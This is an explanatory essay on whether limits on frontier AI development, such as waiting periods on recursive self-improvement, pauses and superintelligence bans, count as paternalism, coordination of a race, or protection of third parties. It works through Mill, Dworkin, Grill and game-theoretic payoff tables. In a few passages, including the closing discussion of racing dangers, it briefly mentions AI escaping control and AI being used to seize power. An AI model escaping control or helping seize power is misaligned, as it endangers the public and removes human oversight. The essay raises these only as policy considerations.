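# Coordination Failure and Paternalism as Grounds for Limiting AI Development

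## The two grounds for a limit, and the AI limits in question

People use paternalism and coordination failure, among other grounds, to argue for or against limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A paternalistic rule stops people from doing what they want because the rule-maker thinks it would be bad for them. A rule that ends a coordination failure lets competitors get something they already want but cannot get alone, because each expects the others to press ahead. Both kinds of rule restrict somebody, and they can look the same from the outside. The difference became more urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems said publicly that their industry should slow down.

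One proposed limit can fit both descriptions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November 2026, outlines a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of the outline's five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

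Someone might defend the waiting period as a guard against bad judgment. On this view, some companies are so eager, or so sure of themselves, that they would set a new model to work on its successor the day it finished training. They cannot see that this mistake would hurt them, so Congress has to stop them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", which fits this defence because "ill-advised" suggests that the companies would be misjudging their own interests. The same defence can apply to the public, on the grounds that people want better models quickly and will happily pay for them without understanding the consequences for themselves.

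The same 60 to 90 days can also be seen as a truce. Every company would like time to study a new model before using it to build the next one, but none takes that time because a rival that didn't wait would pull ahead. A law that binds all of them removes the reason to hurry. Amodei (2026) argued this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the legislative outline, claiming that slowing down together would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rivals seemed to agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right, according to *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026).

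A company has some reason to fear waiting alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, a company that gave up all AI help for 90 days would fall roughly six weeks behind a rival that kept it. This crude estimate may be too high, because the company could still use its older models, or too low, because a new model might be a far better researcher than the old ones. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

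It matters which description is right because they call for different defences. Suber (1999) writes in *Paternalism* that paternalism is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means, and adds that paternalists suppose they can make the wiser decision. Anyone who defends the waiting period as a guard against bad judgment therefore has to explain why a legislator's view of what is good for OpenAI or Google should override the company's own. The truce seems to need no such explanation, since it takes the companies' wishes as they are. Its defenders do need evidence that the companies have those wishes, and a post on X is fairly weak evidence. They also have to address any company that never wanted a truce.

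### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a three-part analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party treats another paternalistically when

- it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- it does so without the other's consent, and
- it does so only because it believes that this will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

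A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety meets all three conditions, at least for riders who would rather go without. An act that fails any one of the conditions is not paternalistic. Someone who only argues with a motorcyclist about helmets has not interfered. A surgeon who removes an organ has interfered drastically, but Grill (2012) points out in *Paternalism* that the operation is not paternalistic if the patient genuinely consents. Grill notes that many authors add a fourth condition, that the paternalist feels superior in some way to the person interfered with.

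Whether a limit on AI is paternalistic depends mostly on the consent condition, which philosophers word in different ways. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts the condition as met if the act goes against a person's will, or is contrary or indifferent to his values, preferences or desires. On either wording, a company that wants the waiting period for everybody, itself included, is a poor example of a victim of paternalism. Whether wanting a rule is the same as consenting to it is a harder question.

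Paternalism can also restrict one group to protect another. If a government forbids companies to manufacture cigarettes because smoking harms smokers, it restricts the manufacturers to protect customers who know the risk and buy anyway. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. A rule that stops an AI company from selling something its informed customers want, for those customers' own good, would be paternalistic in the same way.

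### Coordination failure and the prisoner's dilemma

In a coordination failure, each party acts sensibly on its own, but all end up with a result that each likes less than another they could have reached together. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, described the classic arms race this way in a 2023 essay for TIME. Two enemies both spend money on weapons, and neither gains an advantage. Both have wasted the money, but either would have lost if it alone had stopped.

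The standard model of such a trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to wait or to race, which means using the model immediately to help develop its successor. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. A developer's best result is 4 and its worst is 1. A's number comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B races |
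|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 (both study their models, neither falls behind) | 1, 4 (B takes the lead) |
| **A races** | 4, 1 (A takes the lead) | 2, 2 (neither gains on the other, and nobody has studied the models) |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. Neither developer has misread the situation or its own interests, so there is no bad judgment for a wiser person to correct.

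A promise alone does not help, because even if A believes B's promise to wait, racing still gives A 4 instead of 3. A law that takes 2 points from any developer that races does help. If the other developer waits, racing now yields 2 and waiting yields 3. If the other developer races, racing yields 0 and waiting yields 1. Both developers therefore wait, both get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. Each developer would vote for such a law if the alternative were no law.

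Each would also like an exemption from it, since 4 is still more than 3. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule and later complain when the rule restricts it. Grill discusses the old example of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him when he begged for release. Philosophers either do not count the sailors' refusal as paternalism or count it as a special case of a man being paternalistic towards himself.

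A *coordinating limit* is a law that binds people to what they already prefer, provided that it binds the others too. An *overriding limit* binds people to something they do not prefer even when everyone else is bound. The same law can be either, depending on the developers' preferences. If the 2s and the 3s in the table were swapped, both developers would rather race together than wait together, and the law, with a stiff enough penalty, would leave each of them with 2 instead of 3. Nobody can therefore sort AI limits into the two kinds just by reading the bills. One has to find out what the racers want, where "racers" means the companies and states that compete to develop the most capable systems.

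### Third-party protection

The table includes only the two developers. Grace points out that a given player's payoffs in AI can differ from society's, and that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. It may matter a great deal to them whether a model escapes control or helps someone make a weapon.

That introduces a third ground for limits, preventing harm to other people. John Stuart Mill thought it the only good ground for interfering with anyone's liberty, and Dworkin's article *Paternalism*, which is separate from his encyclopedia entry, starts from that principle. Grill gives the example of stopping a robbery for the victim's sake, which is not even impure paternalism because the victim never agreed to be robbed. Cigarette makers differ from polluters in the same way, since smokers have accepted the smoke but people downwind of a factory have not.

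A rule that protects third parties may well override the people it limits. A robber does not want the police to stop him, even if they also stop every other robber. So overriding somebody does not alone make a rule paternalistic, and a limit may still be justified if the racers do not want it.

The waiting period can also be described on this ground. According to Diario TI, Amodei says that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compulsory rules like those for aviation and medicines. That argument would hold even if every AI company were happy to race. The same essay also contains the remark about ill-advised companies, but laws usually have several reasons behind them. A ban on drunk driving, for example, protects both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road. Grill describes how some philosophers deal with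 such cases by applying the word "paternalistic" to a particular reason for a rule rather than to the rule itself. This approach is more useful for AI limits because the people who run AI companies would presumably share in any catastrophe, so almost any argument about public danger includes some concern for the developers' own good.

### Five kinds of AI limit

The limits under discussion differ in severity and also in whom they touch.

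| Limit | What it does | Whom it binds | Intended beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts the development of more capable AI, for a time or until conditions are met | Developers of the most capable models | The public, and developers that would stop if the others did |
| Pacing | Slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without a halt | Frontier companies | The public, and developers that want more time |
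| Waiting period | Keeps a new model out of research on its successors for a set number of days | Frontier companies with a newly trained model | The public, and developers that fear waiting alone |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbids AI that surpasses humans at most intellectual tasks or could take control from them | Anyone who would build, deploy, acquire or distribute it | Humanity at large |
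| Access rules | Restrict who may use a model, or for what | Developers directly, and users through them | Users themselves, or people whom users might harm |

Developers can arrange a pause among themselves, or a legislature can impose one. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* sets out a scheme for developers built around tests for dangerous capabilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, combines a temporary halt to certain advanced models with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports prison terms of up to 20 years for both company decision-makers and individuals outside the companies. Access rules are the most varied of the five limits. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily decided to hold back the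 general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. This is third-party protection, because it restricts all its customers for the sake of people whom a few of them might harm. A rule that kept adults from a chatbot because they might grow too fond of it would be impure paternalism.

One question that depends on keeping the two grounds apart is how much of the case for pauses is about ending a race that the racers themselves dislike. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable "if and only if it included all relevant parties". A racer that answered yes would have a *conditional preference* for restraint, which a pause that bound everyone would satisfy.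 Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei's answer is no. Other people want a halt for reasons that don't depend on what the racers prefer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not merely slow down.

The other question is how often the charge of paternalism mistakes a limit that solves a coordination failure for a paternalistic one. Objections to AI limits often combine different complaints. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but proposed no controls on the officials with the power to shut it down. He also complained that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents shut out new competitors. If the companies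 do not want the limit, and its defenders say that it is for the companies' own good, then distrust of the officials' wisdom is the classic objection to paternalism. If the companies do want it, the officials are enforcing an agreement among them, and the concern is whether they enforce it honestly. The complaint about incumbents is separate from both of these because it concerns the firms left out of the agreement.

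## How to tell a coordinating limit from an overriding one

John Stuart Mill worked through the distinction in his *Principles of Political Economy* (book V, chapter XI). He held that most people judge their own interests better than a government can, but he listed exceptions. In one, he imagines factory hands who work ten hours a day and would all be better off working nine, because their daily wages would stay the same or nearly the same. Since they all want a shorter day, it is not obvious why they would need a law to get one.

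Suppose the wage is a shilling an hour. A man who goes home after nine hours while the rest work ten loses a shilling, if he keeps his job at all, so nobody goes first. An agreement among the workers to stop at nine would not last. If nearly everybody kept to nine hours and still took home ten shillings, a man who stayed for the tenth hour would take home about eleven. Others would copy him until they were all working ten hours for ten shillings again. Mill concluded that workers in this position might need a law that holds all of them to the shorter day. Such a law serves "to give effect to" their judgment of their own interest, in the phrase Dworkin quotes from Mill, rather than to overrule it.

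Mill said that he would not recommend a nine-hour law in the circumstances of his time, and that whether wages would hold up was a question of fact. In the same chapter he objected to limiting women's hours in factories, because he thought factory workers were the only working-class women who were not already drudges, and he wanted women to have more such work. He could therefore oppose that limit as misguided protection and still find a respectable argument for the nine-hour law.

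Dworkin's example is a law that forbids employees to work more than forty hours a week. Critics call such a law paternalistic because employees who wanted shorter hours could have agreed on them voluntarily. Since they have not, the critics conclude that society must be imposing its own idea of their interests. Dworkin replies that employees may want the shorter week and still need compulsion to get it. He grants that some hours laws have paternalistic motives, and claims only that a different justification is available. That justification requires a benefit "recognized as such by all concerned", a condition that is hard for a real workforce to meet.

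Whether a limit coordinates or overrides a person depends on whether they would prefer to have it once they count its drawbacks, such as lost pay or a hot helmet. Most motorcyclists agree, as Dworkin points out, that avoiding head injuries is good, but some would still rather ride without a helmet.

A test for paternalism has to ask customers as well as sellers, which for AI rules would mean a model's users as well as its developer. Dworkin calls a seat-belt law pure paternalism because the people it restricts are the ones it is supposed to benefit. A ban on making cigarettes is impure paternalism, which he suggests may need stronger reasons because the manufacturers lose some liberty for other people's good. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, adds that a ban on selling something is paternalistic because it stops would-be buyers from getting what they want, and restricting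 the seller is only a means to that end.

### Hockey helmets

The best-known modern version of Mill's example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a *Newsweek* report on professional ice hockey, written after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. Players went without helmets out of vanity and fear of ridicule, and because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it foolish not to wear one and said that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

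That is one unnamed player's summary of what his colleagues felt. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) goes further, claiming that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but it does not identify any ballot. The case illustrates well how people can want a rule they do not follow on their own, but it is rather thin evidence that hockey players wanted one.

Unlike Mill's factory, the helmets show that a rule can change what an action means. Schelling observes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. He also mentions boys who would never rent a tuxedo for a school dance but liked the idea of being forced to. Someone can therefore want to be compelled, and not only want his rivals restrained. A chief executive might similarly find it easier to tell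 investors that the law made the company wait than that the company had decided to.

### Three questions and four outcomes

These examples suggest a test, which has to be applied to each person separately because preferences differ. A company or a state can be treated as a person for this purpose.

1. Does this person prefer restraint by all to restraint by none?
2. Would this person hold back alone?
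3. Is that preference for restraint by all the reason for the rule?

The question about restraint by all compares everybody living under the rule with nobody living under it. It leaves out the option of being the only person who disobeys. Mill's worker might like eleven shillings for ten hours best of all, but he still answers yes if he prefers ten shillings for nine hours to ten shillings for ten hours. He may later break the rule even though he favors having it.

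We can tell whether a rule changes what someone does by asking whether he would hold back alone. A player who would wear a helmet even if his teammates went bareheaded will wear one with or without a rule. He may be glad that the rule makes his teammates wear helmets too, or he may dislike compulsion on principle.

We ask about reasons because a limit can suit the people it restricts without being justified by their wishes. Suppose a mill owner would gladly filter his smoke if his competitors had to do the same, and a legislature orders filters to protect people downwind. The order suits him, but it is third-party protection because its defenders would want it just as much if it didn't.

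| Outcome for this person | Prefers restraint by all to restraint by none? | Would hold back alone? | Reason for binding this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating limit | Yes | No | The person's own preference, which he cannot satisfy alone |
| Redundant limit | Yes or no | Yes | None needed, since his conduct stays the same |
| Paternalism | No | No | His own good, as somebody else judges it |
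| Third-party protection | Yes or no | No | Harm to other people |

A limit is overriding for a person who does not prefer restraint by all and would not hold back alone. Whether it is paternalism or third-party protection depends on whose good it serves, which can be hard to tell in a group. Grill imagines three people who each want to punch one of the others, with no two of them after each other. A bystander keeps them apart. All three escape a punch, but all three may be furious, because each cared more about landing a punch than about avoiding one. Grill argues that this only looks like paternalism, because what protects each person is the restraint of somebody else. He does consider it paternalism to stop two brawlers who want the risks as well as the fight, since they take pride partly in risking injury for their team.

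By this reasoning, a helmet rule is paternalistic towards a player who really would prefer that nobody wore a helmet, because his protection comes from his own helmet. A holdout in the AI race is more like one of the punchers, insofar as the danger to it comes from its rivals' systems and not its own.

One rule can produce several of these outcomes at once. Grill notes that many customers are glad that safety law keeps dangerous machinery out of the shops, while others object on principle. On his account, the state treats "libertarian chainsaw buyers" paternalistically, but not most other customers. The question of whether the law as a whole is paternalistic may therefore have no useful answer.

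A coordinating limit can also be bad. Schelling warns in a footnote that the people who want to organise themselves could be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators setting up a monopoly. Every member of a price-fixing ring may prefer restraint by all, be unable to achieve it alone, and welcome enforcement for that reason, so the test would classify their arrangement as coordinating. The test addresses only whether a rule overrides the wishes of the people it binds, not whether it harms others, such as the ring's customers.

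### The worker who wants long hours

If the shorter day doesn't lower the wages of Mill's workers, hardly any of them has a reason to oppose it. Only a man who enjoys the tenth hour for its own sake would rather work ten hours than nine for the same ten shillings. But Mill allowed that wages might fall slightly. Suppose nine hours would pay nine and a half shillings. Most of the workers would give up sixpence for a free hour, but a man with debts might not. He wants to work ten hours whatever the others do, so the law overrides him even if it is a coordinating limit for everybody else.

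Mill preferred to leave such people alone. If a large majority kept to nine hours by custom, he saw no harm in letting a few work longer and earn more. The National Hockey League allowed a similar exemption when it made helmets compulsory. According to the blog Knowledge Problem (2003), only players entering the league had to wear them, and existing players could choose. New players knew the rule before they signed, and the exempt ones would eventually retire.

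Mill doubted that an exemption from a nine-hour limit would last in a factory. An employer can't tell a worker who needs the extra pay to clear a debt from one who simply wants more money, since both offer to work a tenth hour. If enough workers claim the exemption, the limit stops working. In that case the law has to bind the debtor too, and he is owed a justification for it.

The debtor's long hours put pressure on his colleagues, and some people might call that harm. Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, quotes Mill's view that society has jurisdiction once a person's conduct "affects prejudicially the interests of others". But a faster worker also puts pressure on them, as does someone who moves to town and applies for their jobs. If competitive pressure were enough, almost anyone who competed could be restrained. Mill himself says only that the question of interfering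 then becomes "open to discussion". The argument is far stronger when the dissenter's conduct could kill or injure people, as an AI company's might if its model could escape control, but then the harm is a reason for the rule by itself.

A second complaint is that the debtor takes advantage of everybody else. If the others go home after nine hours and he stays, their restraint raises what he earns. Schelling describes coalitions that are worth joining even though the members are "resentful of the free riders". That resentment is easy to share when the free rider wanted the nine-hour day and then cheated on it, but the debtor never asked for the arrangement and was content with ten shillings for ten hours. Fairness might justify taking away the extra he earns from the others' restraint, but it doesn't obviously justify forbidding him to work on the terms he had before.

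Several philosophers, among them Dworkin, Richard Arneson and Joel Feinberg, concluded in the 1980s that a rule is not paternalistic if most of the people it binds want it and it exists for their sake, though they allowed that it may still be unfair to the rest. Adding fluoride to drinking water is a standard example, since nobody can supply it only to the households that agree. Grill calls this position the "willing majority view" and criticised it at length in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009). His most serious objection is that the minority lose an option against their will whether or not anyone calls it paternalism. A vote among patients, for example, cannot replace each patient's consent to an operation. A legitimate parliament may have the authority to bind a minority, but that is a separate and controversial claim about democracy, and such authority would not mean that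 the minority had consented.

A vote count also doesn't show how much each side has at stake. Grill imagines a Spartan barracks where the captain proposes a ban on loitering in the courtyard. Of the warriors, 81% mildly approve and would not have loitered anyway. The other 19% can bear the training only because of their afternoons together in the shade. In his Athenian barracks, 81% are close to despair for lack of conversation and long for a courtyard, while 19% mildly disapprove of building one. The votes are identical, but Grill thinks only the Athenian captain could fairly report that the warriors welcome the plan.

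Some of the votes in a majority may also come from people who would follow the rule anyway. Grill describes a group in which most members hardly ever choose some unhealthy option. This majority votes to abolish it for the good of those who choose it often and want to keep it. He argues that it makes little difference how many people vote this way. They give up almost nothing themselves, and their consent is a way of being paternalistic towards their neighbours.

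The best case against exempting the debtor is that his colleagues badly want the shorter day, they cannot have it if he is exempt, he loses only sixpence, and they could perhaps compensate him. The law then overrides him for the sake of other people, which makes it closer to third-party protection than to paternalism, although "harm" is a strong word for what they would suffer without it. The law becomes paternalistic towards him if its defenders rely on the claim that he would be happier with the free hour.

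### Whether the rule-maker's motive decides

The willing majority view depends on the rule existing for the majority's sake, which can be read as a claim about the lawmakers' motives. On this motive-based view, the same nine-hour law is paternalistic if legislators passed it to save workers from their own greed for wages, but not if they passed it because the workers asked for it. This view has some appeal because people dislike paternalism partly for its condescension, which is an attitude of the legislator.

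Lawmakers' motives are hard to use as a test because, as Grill points out, hundreds of them may vote for one law, some to benefit the people it restricts, some to benefit others, and some out of party loyalty or to advance their careers. If a single benevolent motive is enough to make a law paternalistic, almost every protective law will be, but if benevolence has to be the only motive, one lawmaker's career ambitions would keep the law from counting as paternalistic. Laws also outlive the people who passed them. Dworkin mentions a motorcycle helmet law in Rhode Island that may have begun as pure paternalism. The state's supreme court upheld it because injured riders might end up living at public expense, an argument Dworkin found dubious.

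*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* distinguishes judging a policy-maker from judging a policy. A senator who votes for the nine-hour day to win a bet deserves no credit for it, but he has not overruled any worker who wanted the law. For this test, the reason for a rule is therefore best understood as the argument its defenders rely on, which can be identified by checking what happens if that argument fails. Someone who defends a waiting period for AI companies as a truce should be ready to drop it, or find another defence, on learning that the companies do not want one. If the news would make no difference to them, they were relying on some other argument.

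### Which preference counts

The test depends on what people prefer, which we can judge by at least three things: what they do, what they say, and what they would want if they knew more.

People's conduct shows whether they will hold back alone, but very little else. A hockey player who skates without a helmet might vote for or against a helmet rule, and his conduct doesn't reveal which. The Taipei Times column makes the same point about wages. If somebody takes a risky job at $1,000 over a safer one at $900, economists conventionally infer that he values the extra safety at less than $100. But he may be trying to keep up with other families bidding for houses near good schools, and he might support a safety rule that applied to all of them. The column therefore recommends looking at the rules that people support.

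However, a declaration is worth little when nothing holds the speaker to it. After Green's injury another player, Don Awrey, told reporters that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said. Schelling notes that viewers of the local television channel knew he did not. Awrey had promised to act alone, so breaking his promise does not prove that he opposed a helmet rule. A racer also risks little by praising a limit that has no chance of becoming law. A secret ballot removes the pressure to look brave, and a binding one is better still because the voters have to live with the result.

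People do make mistakes about rules, so it is more tempting to go by what they would want if they were better informed. The blogger at Knowledge Problem argued, from penalty statistics and what she called "casual empiricism", that compulsory helmets made hockey more violent. Economists call people's tendency to take more risks when something protects them the Peltzman effect. The evidence is loose, but if she was right, some players who wanted the rule might have opposed it had they known. Better information can remove support for a coordinating limit as well as create it.

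A problem arises when someone else decides what the better-informed person would say. Later in his article, Dworkin suggests judging paternalistic measures by what "fully rational individuals" would accept as protection, and compares such measures to social insurance policies against our own irrationality and ignorance. He is openly looking for a justification of paternalism. But if we used the same idea to decide whether people want restraint by all, we would lose the distinction between coordinating and overriding limits. Because nobody is fully rational, a legislator could tell any dissenter, even a man who wants to ride without a helmet, that his wiser self agrees with the rule and that the law is carrying out his real wishes.

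*Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* encounters a similar problem with costs and benefits. Suppose a policy-maker adds up a rule's net effects on everybody, including benefits that the dissenters say they do not receive. For example, healthier teeth count as a benefit to people who oppose fluoride, whether or not those people value them. Grill shows that who consented then matters only indirectly. The rule for weighing consent has become ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

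It is safer to go by what people actually prefer now. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, holds that paternalism is essentially the overriding of a person's own judgment of what is good for him. Later approval does not change this. His example is a group of young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. Stopping them for the sake of their future selves still overrides their present choice.

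Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which allows interference when a choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because it rests on a factual mistake. If a player goes without a helmet because he thinks head injuries are rare, soft paternalism could justify stopping him for long enough to show him the figures. Once he understands them, we can ask him again whether he would rather have everybody in helmets or nobody. If he still says nobody, a rule that makes him wear one for his own good is hard paternalism, which overrides fully voluntary choices. Arneson thinks such rules can be right, but they need to be defended as hard paternalism.

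## Which game the AI race is

Game theorists classify a rivalry with much the same questions as those in the test for a coordinating limit. They ask whether each side would prefer that both wait or that both race, and what each would do if it knew the other would wait, or knew the other would race. Writers on AI often call any race that the racers might regret a prisoner's dilemma, but that game fits only one set of answers. The rivalry could also be one of three other games, which call for different laws or for none.

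### Four games

Each side faces four possible outcomes: both sides race, both wait, it races while its rival waits, or it waits while its rival races. The games differ in how each side ranks these outcomes.

| Game | A side's ranking, best to worst | What the side does | A limit on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both wait, wait alone | Races whatever the other does | Overrides them |
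| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both wait, both race, wait alone | Races whatever the other does | Coordinates them, but needs a penalty |
| Assurance game | Both wait, race alone, both race, wait alone | Does what it expects the other to do | Coordinates them, and trustworthy information may be enough |
| Harmony | Both wait, race alone, wait alone, both race | Waits whatever the other does | Is redundant |

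In a deadlock, both sides would rather race than have a law stop them, so the law's defenders can't claim to be giving the racers what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do want the law. Better information about each other can't replace it, because each side would race even if it knew the other would wait, which is also why a promise to wait was not enough in the earlier example.

Information does help in an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each side would wait if it were sure the other would too, but races if it isn't sure. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In one both sides wait, and in the other both race. Two rivals can therefore race for years although both would rather stop and neither would cheat on an agreement. Inspectors whom both sides trusted might be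 enough to end the race. The threat of a penalty would also reassure both sides, though neither would have to suffer it.

Harmony is so common that people hardly notice it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody has a reason to do it. She argues that if people came to see some kind of AI as almost certain to kill its makers, spreading that information might be most of the coordination they needed.

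### How the chance of disaster changes the game

One rivalry can become any of the four games as the danger grows. Suppose that waiting together is worth 6 to each of two companies. If both race, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise each gets 7, which is more than 6 because the benefits of AI arrive sooner. A company that races alone can take more care, without a rival at its heels, so the chance of disaster is only half as great. If all goes well, it gets 10 and the company that waited gets 1. These are invented numbers, like those in the earlier table, and they give each company the following expected payoffs:

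- both wait: 6
- both race: 7(1 − *p*)
- race alone: 10(1 − *p*/2)
- wait alone: 1(1 − *p*/2)

| Chance of disaster in a joint race | Both wait | Both race | Race alone | Wait alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 0.95 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 6 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 85% | 6 | 1.05 | 5.75 | 0.58 | Assurance game |
| 95% | 6 | 0.35 | 5.25 | 0.53 | Harmony |

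The game is a deadlock when *p* is below about 14%, because a joint race, with a payoff of 7(1 − *p*), is better for both sides than joint restraint, with a payoff of 6. From there to 80% it is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint restraint is now better than a joint race, but racing alone, with a payoff of 10(1 − *p*/2), is better still. Between 80% and about 92% it is an assurance game, because racing alone is worse than joint restraint, but joining a rival's race is still better than waiting alone, which has a payoff of 1 − *p*/2. Above 92% waiting is better whatever the rival does, and the game is harmony.

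How much the companies need to trust each other also changes within the assurance game. At 81%, a company should wait only if it is about 94% sure that the other will wait too. At 85% it needs to be about 66% sure, and at 90% only 23%. An agreement therefore needs very good inspectors just above the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, even though neither company is tempted to cheat.

Few people would put the chance of disaster at 80%, but the assurance game can matter at much lower chances. The boundaries are this high only because a disaster counts as 0 here, barely worse than the 1 that a company gets for losing the race. Someone who takes disaster to mean human extinction might give it −90. The game would then be a deadlock only if the chance of disaster were below 1%, a prisoner's dilemma up to 8%, an assurance game up to about 12% and harmony above that. Two people who agree that the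 chance is 10% can therefore still disagree about the game, since it is a deadlock if disaster counts as 0 and an assurance game if it counts as −90.

Suppose that both companies put the chance of disaster at 10% and a regulator puts it at 50%, and that disaster is again worth 0 to all of them. Each calculates correctly from its own estimate. The regulator expects the companies to get 3.5 each from the race when they could have 6, so it proposes a law to help them out of the trap. The companies expect 6.3 each from the race, so they think the law would leave them worse off.

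The test for what kind of limit this is depends on what people actually prefer, so the companies' own estimate of the danger has to settle the question. Even if the regulator is right about the danger, the law overrides the companies' preferences, and the regulator can't defend it as merely solving their coordination problem. The regulator may still have a good case. Arguing that the companies have made a factual mistake that will hurt them is paternalism, perhaps of the soft kind that Feinberg accepted. Arguing that the disaster would reach everyone else is an appeal to third-party protection.

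Racers can also disagree with each other about the risk. Suppose company A puts the chance of disaster at 85% and company B puts it at 50%. A would wait if B waited, but B would race either way, and once A knows this it will race too. Both would still prefer joint restraint to a race, so a law requiring restraint coordinates them both, though only B needs the threat of a penalty. If B's estimate is 10% instead, B is a holdout that doesn't prefer joint restraint, so the same law overrides B's preference while still coordinating A.

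### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

Opponents of a pause often argue that if America stops and China doesn't, America loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it doesn't show which game the race is, because stopping alone is the worst result in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent must also argue that America would want to race even if China had stopped.

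Grace doubts this kind of claim and uses three games to explain why. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever has more weapons takes ten units from the other side. That is a prisoner's dilemma. In her suicide race, everybody loses everything if anyone builds, so no sensible player builds. Her third game is halfway between these two, with a 50% chance that building destroys both sides. If the other side doesn't build, building is worth −1 on average and not building is worth 0. If the other side does build, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10, so each side wants to do whatever the other does. With her numbers, building alone becomes worse than not building when the chance of destruction passes 45%.

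By the same reasoning, a rule of thumb is that racing alone has a negative expected value once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), where joint restraint counts as zero and disaster is *k* times as bad as winning the race is good. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival. A government that dreads a Chinese victory has a reason to be careful about whom it trusts, but in this simple game the dread is not a reason to race if China has stopped.

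The AI companies' speed can't show which game they are in, because rivals go fast in a deadlock, in a prisoner's dilemma and in an assurance game where trust has failed. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, calls it "a fair response" that the companies are plainly racing and say so, but she claims that going fast is not clearly good for the racers, even from a selfish point of view.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma and revise it. They first set out the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then change one figure at a time. They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size.

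| Step | Both wait | Race alone | Both race | Wait alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than its supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their case for the first change begins with the variety of dangers. An AI might escape control, somebody might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a country losing the race might start a war to stop the winner. Better engineering could solve the problem of disobedient AI without reducing the other dangers. Laws and treaties would help with some of these, but they take time, and racing leaves less of it. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if competition keeps anyone from stopping. And if development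 goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. If these arguments are right, a joint race is worth less, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

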